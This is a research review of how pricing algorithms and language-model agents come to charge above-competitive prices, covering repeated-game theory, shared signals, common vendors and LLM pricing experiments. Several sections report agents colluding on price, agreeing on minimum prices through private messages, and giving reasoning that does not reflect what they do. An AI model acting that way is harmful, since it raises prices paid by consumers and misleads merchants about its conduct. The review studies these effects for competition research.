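A threshold of 0.53 is easy to meet. For a firm that resets its prices weekly and can borrow at 10% a year, next week's profit is worth about 99.8% of this week's. Such a firm would be tempted to cheat mainly if it expected the rivalry to end soon or its cheating to go unnoticed for a long time.

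Sellers need even less patience to sustain lower target prices. For any common price p above 4 and up to 5.5, the threshold is 9(p − 4)/(p + 20).

| Common price | Profit each | Best price for a cheat | Cheat's profit | Patience needed (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 19.25 | 4.125 | 19.53 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 20 | 4.25 | 21.13 | 0.36 |
| 5.5 | 20.25 | 4.375 | 22.78 | 0.53 |

Sellers with a discount factor of 0.6 can therefore sustain any price from 4 to 5.5, and the theory does not determine which. The prospect of retaliation keeps the price up. Without that threat, a signal would be as useless as it is in a single round, but sellers who can already threaten each other can use a signal in several ways.

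### What a common signal adds

Suppose both sellers want to keep prices high, but one aims for 5.5 and the other for 5. The seller at 5.5 earns 18, no more than it would under competition, while the other earns 22. The higher-priced seller cannot tell whether its rival is cheating or had a different target in mind, and it may retaliate. A trade report that both read, giving 5 as the "typical" price, would prevent the misunderstanding. Repeated play creates many equilibria, and identical text is well suited to helping the sellers choose the same one.

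Common information can also expose cheating sooner. If the rival takes k rounds to notice, the cheating seller earns 22.78 in each of those rounds before the price falls, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.53. With a delay of four rounds, δ must be at least 0.85, and with ten rounds, at least 0.94. A feed that shows every seller's price after each round lowers the threshold to 0.53 again.

Sellers who can't observe each other can use a common signal to decide when to punish suspected cheating. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that choose how much to produce and see only the resulting market price. A low price may mean that a firm produced too much, or just that demand was weak. The firms hold output down until the price falls below a trigger level, compete for a fixed number of rounds, and then return to restraint. In equilibrium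 nobody cheats, so every price war starts because of weak demand. The firms know this but have to compete anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't respond to low prices.

The same logic applies to the pricing example. Suppose the sellers cannot see each other's prices, but both see a market index that is low 10% of the time when both charge 5.5 and 50% of the time when one has undercut the other. After each low reading, both charge 4 for a fixed number of rounds. With δ at 0.95, this price war must last at least five rounds to deter cheating. With five-round price wars, an average of ten rounds at 5.5 are followed by five at 4, so each seller earns an average of 19.5 a round instead of 20.25. Both sellers must watch the same index. If each had its own noisy estimate, one might start a price war while the other was still charging 5.5, and they would not know when to stop.

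### When more information makes collusion harder

Information about demand can have the opposite effect. Suppose the 10 in the sellers' demand is an average, and the true figure in each round is equally likely to be 7 or 13, independently of earlier rounds. Sellers who don't know which it is will price for the average, and the threshold stays at 0.53. Suppose instead that a public forecast reveals the figure in advance. In a boom, the best common price is 7, at which each seller earns 36, but a cheat would charge 5.5 and earn 40.5. Cheating therefore gains 4.5 immediately and loses an average of 2.5 in collusive profit in each later round, so the threshold rises to 4.5/(4.5 + 2.5), or about 0.64. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.6 could charge the best common price if none of them knew the state of demand, but if they all know it, they have to charge less than 7 in booms to deter cheating.

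Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner described in 1986 how colluding sellers are more tempted to undercut each other when demand is high. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) ask how an intermediary could reduce this temptation if it knew the state of demand and the sellers did not. In their main model, where the products are identical, sellers profit most if the intermediary reveals the exact level of demand when it is below some cutoff, and otherwise reveals only that it is above the cutoff. The intermediary then recommends the monopoly price given the information it has revealed. Sellers in a boom don't know how large the boom is, so they are less tempted to undercut, and the price is the same throughout the upper range. In milder booms, this price is higher than a fully informed monopolist would charge. Consumers are worse off in every state of demand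 than they would be if the sellers could observe demand for themselves.

Earlier work by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker (2019) found that better demand prediction has mixed effects on collusion, since it lets colluding sellers set more profitable prices but also gives them better opportunities to cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky reach a bleaker conclusion because their intermediary withholds information that would lead to price cuts. Their result requires an intermediary that seeks the highest joint profit for its clients, and clients that have no good demand data of their own. When products differ and demand is linear, as in the example here, the sellers do best with full disclosure. They must still hold down prices in booms, but the gain from fitting prices to demand outweighs that loss.

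Cartels have sometimes kept their members' actions secret from one another as well. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, better information about rivals can hinder collusion in cartels that divide the market among their members, because it helps a firm plan a more profitable deviation. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, describes a real bidding ring that hid the winning bid from the designated losers when it feared defection. A loser who wanted to undercut the winner had to guess how low to bid, and might still lose the contract. An intermediary can keep such information from some firms by sending each a separate message, which is impossible with a document that every bidder reads.

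### Learning algorithms that mislead one another

Economists usually explain prices above the competitive level either by threats or by a seller failing to maximise its own profit. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, give an example of such a failure, in which both sellers make the same mistake and profit from it. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, question whether these are the only two explanations.

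Their sellers use separate algorithms that try out prices to learn which earns most, ignoring what the rival charges. In an appendix, Hansen and colleagues use simple algebra to show how this can lead to high prices. With the demand used above, if the two prices have always moved together, each time a seller raised its price by 1, it lost two units of sales from its own increase and gained one from its rival's. Its records therefore show sales of 10 − p. It concludes that buyers are half as sensitive to its price as they really are, and charges 5.5, the monopoly price. If the prices had moved independently, the records would have shown the true sensitivity and both sellers would have settled at 4. If each price typically moved half as far as the other, they would settle at 4.6.

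The prices move together because of how the algorithms experiment. Hansen and colleagues use a standard method called UCB, for upper confidence bound, which scores every available price in each round:

score = average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the round number and n is how many times the algorithm has tried that price. The second term is a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. The algorithm charges whichever price has the highest score, and picks at random only to break ties.

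Suppose the only prices are 4 and 5.5, and demand has no random element. Both algorithms must try each price once in the first two rounds. If they try them in the same order, each records a profit of 20.25 at the high price and 18 at the low one. If they try them in opposite orders, each records 13.5 at the high price and 22.5 at the low one. Either way, their records are identical, so they choose the same price in every later round. In those rounds, each earns 20.25 at the high price and 18 at the low one. The high price comes to look better, and Hansen and colleagues prove that the share of rounds at the low price shrinks towards zero. In this game, 4 earns more than 5.5 whatever the rival does, but the algorithms stop collecting evidence of this because they no longer charge different prices.

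Random swings in demand break the pattern by making the two sellers' records diverge. Hansen and colleagues simulated sellers with 91 possible prices, a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. After two million rounds, the median price was 0.47 when profits were noisiest and 0.75 when they were least noisy. The two sellers' prices ended within a cent of each other in 3% of the noisiest runs and 69% of the least noisy ones.

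This seems to contradict Milgrom and Roberts, who point out that even players who know nothing about their rivals can reach the competitive outcome by experimenting and then choosing whatever has worked best on average. The difference is probably whether the players' experiments are independent. Hansen and colleagues replaced UCB with a rule under which each seller tried a random price 1% of the time, independently of its rival, and otherwise charged the best price so far. Prices then stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

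The mechanism therefore depends on sellers that use similar, nearly deterministic algorithms, ignore one another's prices, and face steady demand with little noise. The proof also assumes that they set prices at the same time. A seller that looked at its rival's price would soon discover that undercutting it is profitable. Buyers pay as much as they would under tacit collusion, but this is not tacit collusion in the usual sense, because neither algorithm responds to the other.

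Hansen and colleagues also looked for the pattern in the prices of 830 popular products on Amazon, recorded in 2014 and 2015. The prices of the top two sellers tended to be either almost uncorrelated or almost perfectly correlated. Products with the steadiest flow of new reviews, a rough stand-in for steady demand, had higher correlations, and their top two sellers charged more relative to other sellers. This fits the theory, but the researchers could not observe costs, actual demand or which algorithms the sellers used. Many of the correlated pairs may simply have had the same wholesale costs.

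### One developer, two customers

Rival sellers can also get their pricing rule from the same supplier. In 2018 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned that prices might rise if enough of an industry used a single algorithm. Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, finds that the developer has a reason not to raise the average price, because it makes its money from selling the algorithm.

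In Harrington's model, demand changes too fast for two sellers to follow, but a developer offers them a pricing algorithm that can track it. A seller will pay at most the difference between its profit with the algorithm and its profit if it refuses while its rival accepts. An algorithm that kept prices high on average would make refusing attractive, since the seller could undercut its rival and save the fee. The developer therefore leaves the average price at the competitive level. A seller without the algorithm can't follow demand, so its expected profit depends only on its rival's average price. The developer can therefore make prices vary with demand as much as a monopolist would, which raises its customers' profits without making refusal more attractive.

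In the earlier example, a, the first term in demand, equals 7 or 13. If both sellers developed their own algorithms to track demand, each would charge 4 + (a − 10)/3, which is 3 in a slump and 5 in a boom. The developer's algorithm charges 4 + (a − 10)/2, which is 2.5 in a slump and 5.5 in a boom. The average price is 4 either way. With the developer's algorithm, each seller's average profit before the fee rises from 20 to 20.25. Consumers buy the same amount on average but less in a boom, when they want the goods most. Their surplus, meaning what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay, falls from 40 to 38.25 a round.

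This result depends on restrictions that Harrington imposes partly to rule out a cartel. The developer charges a fixed fee instead of a share of profits, and the algorithm cannot react to whether the rival has also adopted it. Without those limits, the developer could set the monopoly price when both sellers had adopted it and a competitive price otherwise. The model also has only one developer, and sellers cannot alter the algorithm's prices. The result also requires demand to vary enough. When demand barely changes, the developer sells to only one firm and commits it to a higher price, and the rival raises its own price by less. With the demand used here, the firm that buys the algorithm would charge about 4.21 and the rival 4.05.

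In *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, Harrington and Ortner (2025) model sellers who can ignore the recommended prices. These sellers want to undercut the recommendation when demand is strong, so the developer threatens to withdraw its service from any seller that does. The average price remains at the competitive level, and prices still respond more strongly to demand, especially when more firms adopt the algorithm. Harrington discloses having worked for a defendant in private litigation over the use of a data analytics company. In a related model in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal find that sellers' prices become more correlated when a common algorithm can use data about rivals' demand.

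All these models assume that sellers correctly judge what an algorithm is worth to them. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Between 45% and 86% did, depending on the version and stage of the experiment. More of them used it when they could override its recommendations, and fewer used it as they gained experience. There was only limited evidence that the algorithm encouraged collusion when people were free to turn it down.

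## Do pricing agents with the same model and prompt charge more than the competitive price?

In most published experiments, two agents using the same language model and instructions usually settle above the competitive price within a few hundred rounds. But changes to the wording of the prompt, the model or the information shown to the agents have lowered prices to the competitive level, and sometimes raised them above the monopoly price.

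Economists first studied this question with much simpler programs. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave each seller a Q-learning algorithm, which learns from experience to estimate the long-run profit from each price. After long training, the algorithms charged more than the competitive price. They also responded to a rival's price cut with their own cuts, which faded over several rounds. Few firms would want to use such an algorithm, because training it is slow and costly and competitors can easily exploit the trained algorithm. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, add that the high prices depend on how the algorithms experiment and on whether both sellers use the same one. A language model doesn't need this training because its developer has already trained it.

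### Two sellers and one prompt

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of both sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units, where the final 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs 1. The competitive price is 1.47, at which each seller earns 22.29 a round, and the monopoly price is 1.92, at which each earns 33.75. If one seller charges 1.92, the other does best at about 1.66, which earns it about 41. By the previous section's calculation, sellers with a discount factor of just 0.4 could still sustain the monopoly price.

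Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each seller's agent made a separate call to GPT-4. The agent read its instructions, the unit cost, a price ceiling and a record of the last 100 rounds, with both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. It also read the plans and insights it had noted in the previous round. The instructions and price record were therefore shared context, while each agent's sales, profits and notes were private. Neither agent saw the demand formula, and nothing in the text they read revealed that the rival was a computer.

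Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions. In both, they told the agent to make maximising long-run profit its top priority and to explore many pricing strategies. In the profit wording, they repeated that it should not do anything to undermine profitability. In the undercutting wording, they invited risky or aggressive experiments and reminded the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither version mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

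Prices ended above the competitive level with both wordings, in 21 runs of each. With the undercutting wording, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, just under halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The profit wording led to substantially higher prices, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. Some of these prices were above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the highest possible.

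The agents already knew what the reminder about undercutting told them. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether pricing below a competitor would typically sell more, agents with either wording answered yes 20 times out of 20. The wording evidently changed what the agents paid attention to, and in a repeated game that can sustain many prices, that may be enough to determine which price they reach.

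The wording gave two separate agents the same inclination, but neither knew that its rival had the same instructions. The wording was therefore not a signal in Aumann's sense, which players follow because they expect others to follow it too. Prices also stayed above the competitive level when the two sellers had different wordings, so the agents did not need identical instructions.

The model and the market were the same throughout, so the wording must explain the difference between the two sets of runs, but not why prices were high in both. To test whether repeated interaction was responsible, an experimenter could run the same agent against a rival whose price is fixed at 1.92. An agent that understood that the rival's price was fixed would move to about 1.66. If it stayed near 1.92, concern about how the rival would respond could hardly justify that price, and the model or the prompt would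 be the more likely cause.

Fish and colleagues also tried to make the agents less patient by adding to the undercutting wording that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. They expected rational agents to charge less as a result, but the average price over 12 runs barely changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689 without the addition. However, the added phrase is as consistent with a discount factor of 0.99 as with one of 0.3, and only a low discount factor would make the monopoly price unsustainable here. The agents' plans mentioned price wars more often after the change.

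Prompt wording had an even larger effect in repeated auctions, where two GPT-4 agents bid for an item worth the same to both and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often bid about that much and kept 0.6% of the value as profit, while those reminded that lower bids mean lower payments kept 11.5%. In these auctions, repetition and a shared model were not enough to keep bids low unless the prompt also mentioned the benefit of bidding low.

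### Fear of price wars

The agents' written plans give some idea of why they kept prices high. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. A text-comparison model classified 221 of these as closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. Agents given the profit wording wrote 49% of all the sentences but 60% of those that mentioned price wars.

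A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the sentences affected prices. They returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and asked it for a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices were 0.039 higher than in the original runs. They were 0.038 lower when the inserted sentence was about undercutting instead. Both treatments erased the notes, so erasing them cannot alone explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

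These effects are real but small, given that the monopoly price is 0.92 above cost. The price-war sentence raised prices by 0.058 for agents with the undercutting wording but only 0.020 for agents with the profit wording, probably because agents with the profit wording were already inclined to avoid price wars.

Fish and colleagues also found that after a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent with the profit wording cut its own by about 0.01 on average in the next round, and one with the undercutting wording by about 0.002. They interpret this as a system of rewards and punishments, which is stronger with the profit wording.

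The punishment looks too weak to deter a profit-maximizing rival, though. The estimates imply that if a rival kept its price 0.10 lower, an agent with the profit wording would eventually lower its own by about 0.02. Even after that response, a seller that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would earn about 39 a round, up from 33.75. Large cuts may provoke a much harsher response than the small price changes in the data did. If they don't, the agents kept prices high to avoid a price war that wouldn't have happened, and those prices depended more on GPT-4's learned expectations about rivals than on these rivals' behavior.

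A model's written reasoning is also an uncertain guide to how high its prices will be. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) scored models on how faithfully their reasoning reflected their behaviour in markets with three sellers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded most, and its faithfulness score was below that of the median open-source model. GPT-5 had the highest faithfulness score and colluded second most.

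### Newer models and longer runs

GPT-4 was already old when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, set to a high level of reasoning. They used the profit wording for both sellers in 21 runs. The mean price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. As a share of the distance from the competitive to the monopoly price, that is

mean: (1.79 − 1.47) / (1.92 − 1.47) ≈ 71%

median: (1.72 − 1.47) / (1.92 − 1.47) ≈ 56%

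Fish and colleagues describe the result as about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, which fits the median price better than the mean. Mean profit was only 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and median profit was 60% of the way. Mean profit was probably lower because a few runs went well past the monopoly price, which raised the average price but lowered the average profit. Fish and colleagues did not test the undercutting wording again, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to phrasing as GPT-4 was.

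The clearest contrary result comes from *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, by Bagaria, Wai and colleagues at Keystone, a consultancy whose work includes competition disputes. The paper used the profit wording and the same demand, but tested two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, in eight runs each of 3,000 rounds instead of 300. Prices started high and then fell toward the competitive level. With o3-mini, a reasoning model, they reached it after 500 to 700 rounds. With GPT-4o they took longer, and in some runs they had not settled there by the end.

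The length of the runs seems to explain the different results better than the models' capability does. Bagaria and colleagues suggest that smarter models compete harder, but GPT-5.2 priced well above the competitive level even though it is a later and more capable reasoning model than o3-mini. Fish and colleagues stopped after 300 rounds, and o3-mini took longer than that to reach the competitive price in Keystone's test. Running GPT-5.2 for 3,000 rounds would show whether its prices also fall. The results for GPT-4o are harder to interpret because it found the most profitable price in only a third of runs when it was the only seller. If it misses the monopoly price when it has a rival, the reason may be the same.

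Even if prices eventually fall, buyers may wait a long time. 500 rounds take three weeks for a shop that changes its prices hourly, but 16 months for one that changes them daily. Bagaria and colleagues expect that prices could stay inflated for a while in industries that adjust them less often.

### The same game with different models

The most direct way to measure the model's contribution is to change only the model and keep the market the same. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports 20 runs for each of four inexpensive models, with all the sellers in a run using the same model. The researchers scored profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level.

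| Model used by all sellers | Average score | What the prices did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | Settled on one price within 10 to 15 rounds, near the monopoly price in 17 runs |
| Gemini | 0.72 | Also settled early, but in 4 runs stuck at an opening price far above the monopoly price |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | Fell close to the competitive price in half the runs and stayed high in the rest |
| GPT | −0.15 | Drifted far above the monopoly price in 14 runs and fell below cost in 2 |

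GPT's score was negative even though its average price of 2.62 was higher than a monopolist would charge. The high prices drove customers away, so the sellers earned little. Customers who still bought paid more than they would have under successful collusion. If a study reports only profits, readers can therefore think this market was good for consumers when it was the worst of the four.

Sellers can also match prices without usefully responding to each other. In four of the Gemini markets, the agents happened to start at 3.00 and stayed there, although each earned less than half of the competitive profit. This correlated behaviour harmed both the sellers and their customers. In the Claude markets the behaviour benefited the sellers, but a stable price alone is not enough to tell whether they kept it up from fear of retaliation or from habit.

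*Faithful yet Collusive* found a similar divide between models in markets with three sellers. All three frontier models kept prices above the competitive level, while almost all of the smaller open-source models priced below it. A more competitively worded prompt lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the drops could have been due to chance. The prompt had clearer effects on two small models, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B. So the large effect of wording on GPT-4 may not carry over to every newer model.

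Stronger wording in the prompt can still override a model's pricing tendency. Keppo and colleagues found that an explicit instruction not to collude brought the average price down to 1.04, barely above cost and well below the competitive price.

### One model that learns from both sellers

The models did not change during these experiments. Fish and colleagues note that their agents' queries were not used to train GPT-4. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses what could happen if two sellers rely on the same model and its developer keeps retraining it.

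In their theory, the model's propensity is its bias towards recommending a high price, and its output fidelity is how closely its recommendations follow that bias. Firms raise fidelity when they configure the model to give robust and reproducible answers. Retraining then changes the propensity. A later version of the paper, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, describes these updates as driven by performance, with feedback pooled from the sellers.

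A simplified example with the previous section's demand shows how this can raise prices. Each seller charges either 4 or 5.5. In every round the model leans towards one of these prices, and the lean is the same for both sellers. Each seller's recommendation follows the lean with a probability equal to the fidelity, independently of the other's. Suppose the model leans high half the time and its fidelity is 0.95. The two recommendations then match 90.5% of the time, and the average profits are

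after a recommendation of 5.5: 0.905 × 20.25 + 0.095 × 13.5 = 19.61

after a recommendation of 4: 0.905 × 18 + 0.095 × 22.5 = 18.43

The high price appears to earn more, so retraining makes the model recommend it more often. As with Hansen and colleagues' learning algorithms, the records are misleading because the sellers seldom charge different prices. With a fidelity of 0.8, the recommendations match only 68% of the time. The high price then earns 18.09 on average and the low price 19.44, so retraining pushes prices down.

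In this example, retraining always leads to the competitive price if fidelity is below about 0.89. At higher fidelity, the result depends on how often the model leans high at the start. At 0.95, a model that starts out leaning high less than about 12% of the time drifts towards the competitive price. One that starts above 12% drifts up until it leans high about 93% of the time, though it still recommends the low price to a seller about one time in nine.

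Cao and Hu prove that the same pattern holds in their fuller model. Below a critical fidelity, only competitive pricing is stable. Above it, collusive pricing is also stable, and the shared model's initial preference determines which one the sellers reach. With perfect fidelity, any initial preference between the two extremes leads to full collusion. When fidelity is high but imperfect, the shared model still occasionally recommends low prices, which gives the sellers plausible deniability.

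Retraining less often can make collusion more likely to persist. A developer that saves money by waiting for a larger batch of data averages out more of the random variation in results, which might otherwise have moved the model back towards competition. As the batches grow, a model that starts on the collusive side of the dividing line becomes almost certain to stay there.

In this theory, the shared model and pooled feedback lead to high prices without any seller having to threaten or even notice its rival. An experimenter could test this by retraining a separate copy of the model for each seller on that seller's results alone. If the copies' pricing tendencies became independent, the low price would again look better. The theory also requires sellers' profits to influence the model's training. This is plausible for a specialist pricing vendor, but there is no evidence that the developers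 of general-purpose models train them this way.

### Rewriting the instructions

A developer can also adjust the prompt instead of the model. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) gave two pricing agents the same strategic guidance and had another language model revise it over three rounds. After each round, this optimiser read both agents' complete records from several markets and wrote better general advice. Tian told it not to turn the guidance into a channel for secret messages.

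The agents charged more than the competitive price even before the first revision of their guidance. Optimisation did not significantly change their total profit, but it made prices steadier and divided the profit more evenly, so each agent's profit came closer to its share under monopoly. The revised guidance recommended keeping a stable discount relative to the rival, avoiding ties and looking for the limits of the market. This guidance had similar effects in markets with different demand that were not used in the optimisation.

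The statistical evidence for the improvement is modest, as a difference this large between the first and last versions would arise by chance about 3% of the time. It is also unclear whether the agents needed shared guidance. The optimiser saw both sellers' records and wrote for both, much like a vendor with two competing customers. A useful comparison would give each seller its own optimiser, which saw only that seller's records and tried to raise only that seller's profit. If prices became just as steady, two firms that never shared a vendor could reach the same result by improving their prompts separately.

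*Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) tested prompts written in ordinary business language in a market where firms choose how much to supply and the total supply determines the price. It built on earlier experiments like those in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), where agents selling several products learned to divide the market between them.

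In Jain and Kiran's test, two firms used Google's Gemini to decide how much of each of two products to make. A competitive prompt asked each agent to outperform its rival, dominate the market and use aggressive tactics. A neutral prompt asked for efficient decisions and a balance between supply and demand. The firms had split the market perfectly after two rounds with the neutral prompt, each dominating one product, but took five rounds to reach only a partial split with the competitive prompt.

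The result is consistent with the effect of the undercutting wording on GPT-4, but it is weak evidence. Each version ran for ten rounds, and the prompts differed in many phrases at once. Jain and Kiran also give no competitive benchmark, so the size of the harm to buyers is unknown. Many runs that changed one phrase at a time would show whether the word "efficiency" itself speeds up the split.

In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026) found prices above the competitive level in a two-seller market without any instruction to collude. Outcomes differed between English and Portuguese prompts, so the language of the prompt may also matter.

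### What the agents can see

Two sellers can use the same model and still price very differently if their software presents the market differently. Bichler and colleagues tested this in a market with stronger price competition than the one Fish and colleagues used. The products were identical and the cheapest seller got all the customers, so the competitive price was close to cost. Most conventional learning algorithms eventually reached that price. The main exception was UCB, the method Hansen and colleagues studied. Two UCB sellers stayed near the highest price allowed.

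Language model agents with a setup like that of Fish and colleagues also kept prices high. They read the raw history of both sellers' prices and posted a new price every round. Other agents read a summary of their own past profits and, every 25 rounds, gave a set of probabilities that software used to draw the next prices. When both sellers used this second setup, prices moved towards the competitive level.

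Both pairs of agents met repeatedly, so repetition alone did not keep prices high. An agent with the raw price record can easily notice that its rival has held its price, and do the same. With a summary, the agent sees a failed attempt at a high price only as a poor profit, and shifts towards lower prices. But the two setups differ in several ways at once. Hiding the rival's prices and changing nothing else would show how much that part of the shared context affects prices.

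*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel for messages, the agents started to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Because the agents reached this agreement by communicating, the game provides little evidence about agents that never communicate.

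Anthropic then removed all the direct channels. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed the prices. Anthropic calls this collusion, but it does not report how the prices compared with the competitive level. Sellers with identical costs and products would also match to the penny if they all charged the competitive price. To tell whether the agents charged more than that, we would need to compare the posted prices with the wholesale cost of 10, ideally with and without the board.

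Similarity between agents can also undermine cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Competing sellers that use identical agents may therefore drop a high price together as readily as they adopt it.

### Prompts that come with the product

In January 2024, OpenAI opened a store where users can share customised versions of ChatGPT. Fish and colleagues found that the store already offered several versions for setting prices. Bichler and colleagues report that AI vendors now publish templates for merchant agents that connect to a shop's catalogue, stock, prices and advertising campaigns. These agents can prepare price changes for a person to approve.

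None of the experiments included a person who approved the prices, and the number of merchants who keep a vendor's default instructions is unknown. Approval would probably catch the absurd prices that some GPT markets reached. It is less likely to catch a price of 1.79 where competition would give 1.47, because the merchant doesn't know the competitive price and the agent's explanation, that it is avoiding a price war, sounds like ordinary business sense. Asking the agent wouldn't help much either. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, and it said no.

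## Does the effect survive when firms use different models, data or goals?

Prices usually stay above the competitive level when sellers use different agents, but often by less than when the agents are identical. Some differences prevent the agents from settling on a high price. Other differences lead one agent to keep its price high while its rivals charge slightly less, and prices can then be as high as between identical agents, or higher.

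Keppo and colleagues started with two identical agents and changed one thing at a time. The agents ran on an openly available version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters. They competed in the market that Fish and colleagues used, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. In each round, an agent read a discount factor, the strategy it last wrote down, and up to 100 rounds of its own results and its rival's prices. A run ended once the two prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Each pairing had ten runs.

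| Pairing | Average price | Above the competitive price | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Both patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Patient agent and fixed Q-learning algorithm | 1.51 | 2% | Never |
| Patient agent and Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | Never |
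| Both patient, with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |

For the pairs that never settled, the table gives the lower of the two prices in the last round, so their average price was higher than the figure shown.

### Unequal patience

The prompts gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient agents a factor of 0, which means that only the current round's profit counts. Two impatient agents charged the competitive price, as theory predicts. When one agent was patient and the other impatient, the price rose by 10%, less than half the rise with two patient agents.

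Keppo and colleagues interpret this as weakened collusion, because the threat of a future price war cannot deter an agent that ignores the future. But then it is unclear why the price was above the competitive price of 1.47. One possible reason is that a seller's best price rises with its rival's. If the impatient agent always chooses the best price for the current round, the patient agent does best by charging about 1.64, and the impatient agent responds with about 1.55. With 100 potential customers, the patient agent earns 23.7 a round and the impatient one 29.5, compared with 22.3 each at the competitive price.

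Economists call this price leadership. It requires no threat, because the leader itself gains from keeping its price up, though the follower gains more. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged an average of 1.65, almost exactly the best price for a leader, and the impatient agent charged 1.60.

### Unequal data

In another pairing, both agents were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices. In theory, a seller that is less likely to be caught needs more patience to resist cheating. With the linear demand used earlier, the discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price rises from 0.53 to 0.69 if the rival notices a price cut only half the time, and to 0.92 if it notices one time in ten. The better-informed seller is therefore more tempted to cheat, since its rival cannot see its past prices.

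One run shows how this can happen. The agent without price data settled at 1.60 and stayed there. The informed agent tried 1.65, got no response, and later settled at 1.55 after noticing that its rival's price never moved. Demand had no random element, so the uninformed agent could have inferred the cut from a fall in its sales at an unchanged price, but it evidently did not.

Keppo and colleagues did not run a market in which both agents lacked price data, so their result cannot show whether prices fell because one agent had less data or because the two agents had different data.

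The main pairings were also run five times each with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model. Two patient agents charged an average of 2.31 (57% above the competitive price). The average was 2.00 (36% above) with unequal patience and 2.09 (42% above) with unequal data. All three prices are higher than a monopolist would charge. If both sellers had charged the average price, each of the two patient agents would have earned about 24 a round, barely more than under competition. Each seller would have earned about 33 with unequal patience and about 32 with unequal data, close to the monopoly profit of 33.75. Differences in patience or data therefore lowered prices for buyers but also brought the sellers closer to perfect collusion.

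### A rival that is hard to lead

The Q-learning algorithm first trained against a copy of itself until its strategy stopped changing. It then played the language model agent, either keeping that strategy fixed or continuing to learn. In one run, the language model agent held its price at 1.59, writing that it wanted to "foster cooperation". The Q-learning algorithm's price kept jumping, and the language model agent eventually cut its price to 1.51.

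Keppo and colleagues conclude that Q-learning cannot interpret a steady price as an offer to cooperate. The algorithm does respond to its rival, since it chooses each price based on both prices from the previous round. But it learned those responses by training against a copy of itself, and they seem to have helped little against an unfamiliar opponent.

A seller that ignores its rivals can have an even stronger effect. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) added a third seller with random prices to a market with two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. The agents' prices fell below the competitive level for a market with such a seller, with both prompts from Fish and colleagues. An agent that doesn't undercut a random seller gets nothing in return, because that seller's next price will still be random.

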